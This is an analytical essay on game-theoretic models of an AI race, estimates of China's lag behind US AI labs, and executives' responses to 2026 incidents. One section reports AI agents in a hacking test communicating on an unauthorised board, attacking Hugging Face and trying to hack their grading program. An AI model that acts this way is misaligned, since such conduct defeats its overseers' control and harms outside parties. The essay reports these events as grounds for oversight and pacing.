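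Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control is more original. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But sudden improvement would also leave researchers little time to develop new ways of controlling each system. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of, so on their argument, people who make the advantage from winning sound larger are also describing a more dangerous system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

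They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs:

| What happens | This country's payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither country races | 10 |
| This country races alone | 2 |
| Both countries race | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 |

The payoffs fit the accompanying description only if the table lists the column player's number first, which is the reverse of the usual order. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine. A government would therefore give up on restraint only if it thought the chance that its rival was racing was above eight in nine, so race talk would have to be very persuasive to start a race.

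Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint. A mild preference doesn't change the type of game, but it makes restraint fragile. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a government would need to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself, and a few alarming speeches might change its mind.

In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. If it put China's chance at 5 per cent, it would hold back. Claims about what China is doing can therefore determine whether the United States builds, without changing anyone's opinion of Chinese rule.

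Katzke and Futerman may be too optimistic that governments could verify an agreement. They think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But the companies closest to building such systems also sell chatbots and coding tools to the public, and they use the same kind of data centres for both.

Katzke and Futerman also list Altman's op-ed and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* among texts that favour something like the Manhattan Project, though neither proposed a single government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did recommend to Congress such a programme to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman found that this view had not yet had much influence on policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead, which needn't involve a race to superintelligence.

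### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since worked out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is closer to a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first.

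A country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating alone. If this gain is greater than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the countries face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 2.5. Accelerating alone gains 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, which is less than *c*, so restraint can hold. If both governments believe that finishing second is worth only 1, the gain rises to 2.7 and restraint collapses. Restraint would be stable again if both were convinced that *c* is 3. Race talk thus raises the gain from accelerating and talk of misalignment raises *c*, so an executive who does only one of them changes the balance.

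Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. If the prize outweighs the danger, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and normal development brings large benefits in the meantime. Saying that AGI is a year or two away can therefore encourage racing too. Governments can threaten to retaliate against a rival that accelerates, but only if they can detect the acceleration.

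A drawback of this model is that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival accelerates, a country gains no safety by holding back, so a mutual race is always stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the risk depend on how careful the winner was, as Armstrong and colleagues did. It also allows a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's safe victory for a country that would get nothing from that victory, whereas the model above treats the two as equally bad for such a country.

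In the model, a country can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with no risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a careful rival is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *W* measures the winner's advantage and is similar to enmity. When *W* = 1, a country gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.

Their formulas give these results for two equally capable countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible:

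| Winner's advantage | Mutual pause becomes stable when *C* exceeds | Pausing is best whatever the rival does when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Making victory sound more decisive raises both thresholds, so a government has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause. Between the two thresholds, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

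A lead changes the result. If one country is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a rival gains by racing, and *W* is 1, the leader will pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. That supports the case for using a lead to be careful. But the follower keeps racing until *C* exceeds about 3.6, so the leader pauses alone when *C* is between those values. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, much as ignorance made teams safer in the older model.

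Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could serve each country's own interests, and that it is becoming more plausible because governments see losing control as more harmful than before. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and it includes Biden's order on safety test results, which Trump revoked in 2025. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to check their choice of examples, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

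Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also found that cooperation against the spread of AGI could become possible once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

### What the models assume

These models can show that a conclusion follows from its premises and which premise would have to change to reverse it, but not that the premises are true. Nobody can measure enmity or *W*, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to a *d* of 0.2, so Congress can't use the formula *d*/*e* to work out how long American companies could safely pause.

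In most of these models, the race also ends as soon as one side builds the system, although Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might go on to build its own.

The newer models also treat each country as a single player that wants to survive and prosper, a simplification that matters more for executives' speech. Roussel and colleagues note that politicians also compete at home, for example to win the next election. Companies do too, and a company may profit from persuading its government that a rival's victory would be catastrophic, even if that makes the race more dangerous for everyone. None of these models includes a player who gains from talking about the race.

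The models also take each country's beliefs about its rival as given. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence determines what the United States does, but that estimate is a claim about Chinese companies and officials that people can check.

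## Whether China is racing and how far behind it is

Katzke and Futerman's example depends on the probability that China will build superintelligence. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but people can read what the Chinese government has told companies and officials to do with AI, and they can test how good Chinese models are.

### What Beijing has asked for

The most detailed statement of Chinese AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, a government plan for spreading AI through the country's industries. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The plan's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but commits the government only to "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project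 to build AGI would require.

China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who believe the comparison have little reason to care about developing AI a few months before other countries, since countries benefited from electricity by wiring up their factories.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, hears little in China of the American story in which one lab reaches AGI and opens a new era for humanity. Kwan Yee Ng's explanation is more practical. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so putting everything into scaling up to AGI would make little sense for them. Spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong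 industry and plenty of industrial data. If Ng is right, Chinese labs might pursue AGI that way once they had enough chips.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a similar Chinese approach, which relies more on widespread use and steady improvement than on a single breakthrough. The commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI, so it had no obvious wish to play down Chinese ambitions.

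### The case that China is racing

Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would match the leading American models by early 2027, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from training on the outputs of other companies' models. One Chinese outlet reported that he thought copying might close the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead, while another outlet thought he was trying to avoid angering the White House.

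The main evidence against taking these ambitions at face value is the gap in funding. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The lack of a state project in China is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because companies in the two countries can race each other without either government directing them. The American government hasn't pooled its companies' computing power either, yet OpenAI is trying to build AGI.

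Beijing could also change its mind. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes a speech Xi Jinping gave in July as his biggest on AI so far. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that American chip controls and talk of a decisive strategic advantage could bring about the race they were meant to win. But more attention from Beijing might also mean more restrictions. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political security, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Xi would license a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, lock it down, or let its developer release it.

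People who think China is racing also point to its army. The Cairo Review's writer said the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, drew on papers from 2024 to 2026 and reached a more worrying conclusion. Both could be right, since an army can adapt a model that a civilian company gives away.

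### How many months

Several groups have estimated the lead in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares the best models from each country on an index that combines many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compares American closed models with Chinese open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whom the Hindustan Times quotes, compared results on public tests with those on private tests, whose questions are secret. The American and British governments jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released in July 2026, according to an interview by the Council on Foreign Relations. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the most recent figures, from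 late November.

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models from any country, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Closed models and Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
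| Tveit Ihle | American and Chinese models on public tests, before June 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | The same on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| American and British governments | Hacking skills of Kimi K3 and American models, mid-2026 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | Claude Opus 5.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

For its first estimate, Epoch calculated, for each day, how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. No Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, which is why the range goes up to 14 months.

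Much of the disagreement over how far behind China is comes from the tests. Tveit Ihle says Chinese labs appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, so the American lead looks smaller on questions that labs can see in advance. An American government study in May found a gap about as large as the one on his private tests.

Release dates also affect estimates of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, accepts a gap of six or seven months between public models and would add about two months for unreleased American models.

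Estimates also depend on when people make them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, shortly after the release of Kimi K3, which the research firm Artificial Analysis then ranked third in the world. By mid-September, Kimi K3 was ninth. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the firm's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although the firm had changed its tests by then. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months because of new American limits on renting chips and better defences against copying.

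*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage gap in test scores can't be converted into months. In June, Anthropic's best model scored about 17 per cent higher on average than Zhipu's GLM 5.2, but a Western model as good as GLM 5.2 had come out only four months earlier.

### How many chips

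The United States has far more of the chips that train and run AI than China does, but estimates of its lead depend on whether they compare countries or individual labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, puts the ratio at 9 to 1 between the two countries and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the national ratio at about 10 to 1 in November 2025.

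80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses a ratio of 16 to 1 for the two countries. ChinaTalk gives the same ratio for each country's top labs, including chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and credits it to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

The difference in production is larger. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, largely because export controls deny China the best chip-making machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. China makes up some of the difference with American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on rented servers,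 carrying the training data in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives.

The American advantage depends partly on US export policy, which *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Strange Loop Canon's reply to Astral Codex Ten, argues could shrink it from 30:1 to 1.7:1. Enforcement can work, as when Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports under American pressure and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

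### Following closely behind

China's models are better than its chip supply would suggest. ChinaTalk argues that this is because Chinese labs stay close behind American ones, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

One way to catch up is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer may have spent heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. A lab that distils gets some of the same skill for much less. When DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

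Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, explains their progress. But The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation is widespread and that Beijing encourages it as a cheap way to get AI into factories.

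Followers can also copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and buy training materials for far less a few months after American labs paid full price. They can read research blogs, hear gossip at San Francisco parties and steal secrets.

The claim that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation starts from the American advantage in chips. IFP estimated from past progress that a 16 to 1 advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. A 16 to 1 advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. Distillation therefore offsets about two doublings, which agrees with the 80,000 Hours estimate that it is like having four times as many chips.

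If the same rule holds for other ratios, it gives these leads.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead from chips alone |
|---|---|
| 30 to 1 | About 16 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | About 10 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | About 6 months |
| 1.7 to 1 | About 2.5 months |

The row for 3.5 to 1 is a problem for the 13-month claim. If the right comparison is between one American lab and one Chinese lab, as in Parrack's figure, the difference in chips alone predicts roughly the measured lead, and distillation explains little of it. IFP used evidence from DeepSeek's distillation experiments as well as subtraction, but ChinaTalk's writer admits that such evidence is scarce.

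Chan told Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only a limited amount, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese labs' published work. ChinaTalk's writer replies that American labs can use those innovations too, and that labs with more chips can run more experiments and so find more of their own. The reply is reasonable for published methods. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, reached a result similar to IFP's. He estimates that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

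### What a slowdown would cost

The usual fear is that China would keep going at the same speed if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would look like during a slowdown. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States.

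As an invented example, suppose American labs are seven months ahead and work at half speed for a year. If Chinese labs keep up their full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If Chinese progress slows by a quarter because there is less American work to follow, the lead shrinks to four months. The more Chinese labs depend on American work, the less of its lead the US would lose by slowing down.

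ChinaTalk's writer considers two kinds of policy. In the first, governments or companies limit how much computing power goes into developing new models, or how far AI can automate AI research. The writer expects this to shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. By IFP's figures, halving the computing power behind American models would eventually shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. A three-quarters cut would shorten it by 6.5 months, or about the whole measured lead if Chinese labs kept gaining as much from distillation.

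In the second, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If they held every model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But this would not slow the growth of capabilities, and it would do little about models that misbehave before release, like the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026.

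Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If such defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs will depend less on American work, and an American slowdown will do less to slow them. So people who want a slowdown can't count on both a 13-month lead and China slowing down when America does.

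### Whether the United States can afford it

Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks whether it is safe for national security. One way to pace would be to cap the computing power that labs use for research while still letting them put AI to use. He thinks the main American advantage is a lead of several years in chips, which matters more than the lead of a few months in models.

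Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as many chips as its rival can do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because experiments don't all speed up when run side by side. An American lab with that lead could match its rival's speed using about 29 per cent of its own chips. If it spent twice as much computing power on research as its rival, it would use about 57 per cent of its chips and still move about 1.4 times as fast, leaving the rest for safety and security work. Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow labs down, since accidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that it would give labs time to protect their models from spies.

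Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. He says a leading American lab could match half of China's total computing power using a small fraction of its own, but that doesn't fit easily with his 3.5-to-1 ratio between leading American and Chinese labs. If a leading Chinese lab had a tenth of the country's chips, its American counterpart would have 35 per cent of the Chinese total and could not match half of it. The Hindustan Times is more reassuring, saying that each of America's tech giants has more computing power than all its Chinese competitors together. China would also need time to pool its chips, and it has not started.

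The second and most serious of the three dangers is that export controls fail while American labs are going slowly. An advantage of 1.7 to 1 would leave little margin. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January, then said on 16 November that it would restrict chip sales further, so a plan for pacing can't assume that the controls will last.

The third is that the United States loses its lead by accident. Parrack points out that even if Chinese models were as good, the United States could run about nine times as many in its economy and armed forces. A lab that fell three months behind could also catch up in a little over three months by working 1.9 times as fast as its rival. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to begin just then would still worry, because the rival's better AI might speed up its research too.

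### How far ahead is far enough

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. Applying that limit seems to require a figure for the lead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks no measured lead will feel sufficient, because people worry about much more than models.

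She goes through several of their reasons:

- China produces many AI researchers. But of 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
- China's surveillance provides a lot of data. But labs in both countries begin training mostly on the same internet, and recent gains come more and more from specialised data, in which China's industry is far behind.

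She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few striking examples for the whole picture, and that they move on to another worry when somebody answers the first.

David Sacks's statements support her. In August 2025 he told Fox that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying it was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". In July 2026 he cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow AI down with too much regulation.

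But an official who doesn't know whether the lead is four months or nine has a good reason, beyond anxiety, to plan for four. Qian's argument shows that people who promise to slow down once the lead is larger should say now how large it must be, but it doesn't show that the present lead is big enough.

### Which race argument survives

China's published plans and spending give little support to the claim that Beijing is sprinting to AGI, though they would not reveal a secret programme or a change of policy. Nearly all measurements put China at least four months behind the US, and there is evidence that Chinese labs rely partly on American work. Both findings fit badly with the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead.

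A narrower argument still holds: Chinese companies are capable and ambitious, trail American labs by well under a year, and would probably overtake an American industry that stopped for long enough. How long that would take is uncertain, but it could be a little over a year if Chinese labs worked on their own, or less if they first got close to the American models by copying and then built on them.

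Even this argument needs a reason why a lead of a few months matters. Lawfare points out that the space race had a clear finish and AI has none, since weapons developed in one country have usually spread to others that could build them. The best reply is recursive self-improvement, which could make a short lead permanent. Someone who doesn't expect it soon has much less reason to care about a lead of a few months.

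The narrower argument supports chip controls and better security at AI companies more strongly than it supports opposition to safety testing. The longest review in the order that Trump refused to sign in May was 90 days, which is shorter than any estimate that gives the lead in months. Companies could also have kept training their next models during the review.

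## What executives said after the 2026 incidents

Misaligned AI became a major news story in the summer of 2026, so what executives said in the following months is a test of whether race framing had displaced the subject in their speech. If it had, they would probably have kept talking about China and played down the incidents, or stopped talking about China to discuss them. Under the addition hypothesis, they would have discussed both. Under the limit hypothesis, they would have warned about misalignment but asked for nothing that could make the United States lose its lead.

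### The attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter

In July about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to a shared message board and noticed only after the attack.

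Employees of every leading American AI company also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research, because companies thought they might be close to automating their own research. It did not call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after it came out, and the policy analysts Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. People were already debating the letter when the details of the agents' message board came out, so the attack can't be the only reason the subject returned.

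### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). In January he had ruled out slowing AI substantially, and the tests he proposed in June would have let companies keep training more capable models while they waited for approval. He now wanted to slow progress, though not to halt training.

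He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He thought recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every leading AI company to act as though the incident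 had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

Neither reason concerns China. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that strong evidence of an imminent danger from misaligned AI might make more cooperation with Beijing possible. After the 2026 incidents, he thought he had such evidence and asked for cooperation. His position changed as he had said it might, which is some evidence that he meant what he said in 2025.

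Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, executives had a reason unrelated to China for not asking for a slowdown. But the explanation is also convenient for someone who was building a company on those models, and in 2023 he thought the danger was serious enough to sign a warning about extinction.

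His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
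3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei opens the essay by listing the risks of AI as loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, and mentions authoritarian powers as those who might get AI if careful companies didn't build it. But he thinks competition with China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that they can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing any further would let the Chinese projects pull ahead.

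### How much time the lead allows

Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He wrote that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That depends on how Chinese labs respond.

Suppose American labs would reach the critical level in 12 months at full speed, and pacing stretches that to 24. Chinese labs seven months behind would need 19 months at their usual speed, so they would get there five months before the Americans, and the one-year delay would break Amodei's own limit. But if Chinese progress slowed by a quarter because there was less American work to follow, Chinese labs would need about 25 months, and the Americans would get there first by about a month. With a two-year delay, the Americans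 would stay ahead only if Chinese progress fell to little more than half its usual speed. These numbers are invented, except for the seven-month gap, which is close to recent estimates.

Amodei wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also wanted to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and thought that together these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

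Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months, but the extra lead that would allow for caution might take years to build. Democracies would therefore have roughly their existing lead during the period that worried him most.

### What he wrote about a Chinese lead

Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". He adds that even if those projects avoided the risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

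Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, argues that the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of a state when he turns to China. That is not quite fair, because Amodei's first worry about a Chinese lead is that Chinese AI might be misaligned. The passage's claim about American companies is weaker. Amodei was writing because an American company's agents had broken into another American company, and he had just acknowledged incidents at his own. The passage doesn't show that Chinese labs are any less careful.

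Bauschard has a better point when he asks what a lead consists of. A country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while its rival has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, factories and engineers. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting one country attack the other's infrastructure in a way the other could not detect or recover from. If he is right, Amodei's limit is hard to apply even with an exact figure in months, because a few months' lead on a test might matter far more in hacking than in manufacturing.

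The passage also combines the race with China and misalignment, which executives had seldom done. Altman's 2024 op-ed presented authoritarian AI as dangerous because it would obey its masters, while Amodei's essay presents Chinese AI as dangerous partly because it might not obey them. Misalignment has become one of the reasons to stay ahead of China, and so part of the argument that a careful developer must not drop out of the race.

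### Replies from other executives

Altman replied on X the same day, in a message reproduced in the blogger Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered. Reece thought the agreement was significant because the two men agree on very little.

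Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and named no policy. Altman accepted pacing in principle and the evaluators in particular. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan.

Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Polish broadcaster TVN reported in *Chiny wbrew trendowi* (TVN24) that Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the essay in general terms without addressing its proposals on China. They may have said nothing about those proposals because they agreed with Amodei about chips and saw no need to say so, or because they wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing or Nvidia.

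Kumari reports that Altman named two major risks: people losing control of AI systems and too much power collecting in the hands of one person or company. He wanted safety and alignment techniques to stay ahead of the models' capabilities. His 2024 op-ed had left out loss of control, and he now saw a danger of concentrated power in companies like his own as well as in foreign states. His June 2025 essay shows that the worry wasn't new, but he was now raising it in a public argument about policy.

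Neither Alberto nor TVN24 names Zuckerberg or Huang among the essay's supporters. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the debate, contrasts the AI labs that called for slowing down with "hardware giants" that publicly rejected the claims about risk. Nvidia, most obviously, would lose business if labs trained fewer models. When Huang spoke to lawmakers in December, he used China to argue for selling more chips.

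The supporters had commercial interests too. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But if every company slowed down together, the leader would keep its place, so Anthropic had less to lose by supporting a coordinated slowdown than a company trying to catch up did. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

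### Trump, the accord and the talks with Beijing

Trump rejected the proposal two days after Amodei published it. He called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He repeated that "whoever wins AI wins" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump may also have been reacting to a fall in AI companies' share prices after the warnings, according to TVN24. The Guardian has described him as especially sensitive to the stock market.

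According to Alberto, Altman answered Trump indirectly by raising the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto is being flippant, so his remark is weak evidence. Still, a peace prize isn't given for beating a rival to a technology, which is what Altman had called for in 2024.

Trump soon accepted a small part of the plan. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press (September 2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of those three provisions limits how fast companies may develop AI, so the checks Trump agreed to would delay companies little, if at all, and would not threaten the US lead. For the same reason,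 Meta and Nvidia could sign without accepting that the industry should slow down.

Beijing's first reaction was hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, full of provisions to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the next day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to TVN24, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, cited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to China's cybersecurity and claimed that people were using them as weapons. Xi had said in July that AI should always remain under human control, so Chinese leaders were also combining fear of a rival with fear of uncontrolled AI.

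China's foreign ministry and a leading state newspaper both responded to one chief executive's essay, though it had been unclear whether anyone in Beijing would notice it. They read its proposal to slow down as a plan to hold China back, which was partly correct. Their replies matter for the game models, which predict less safety if a rival becomes more afraid of losing.

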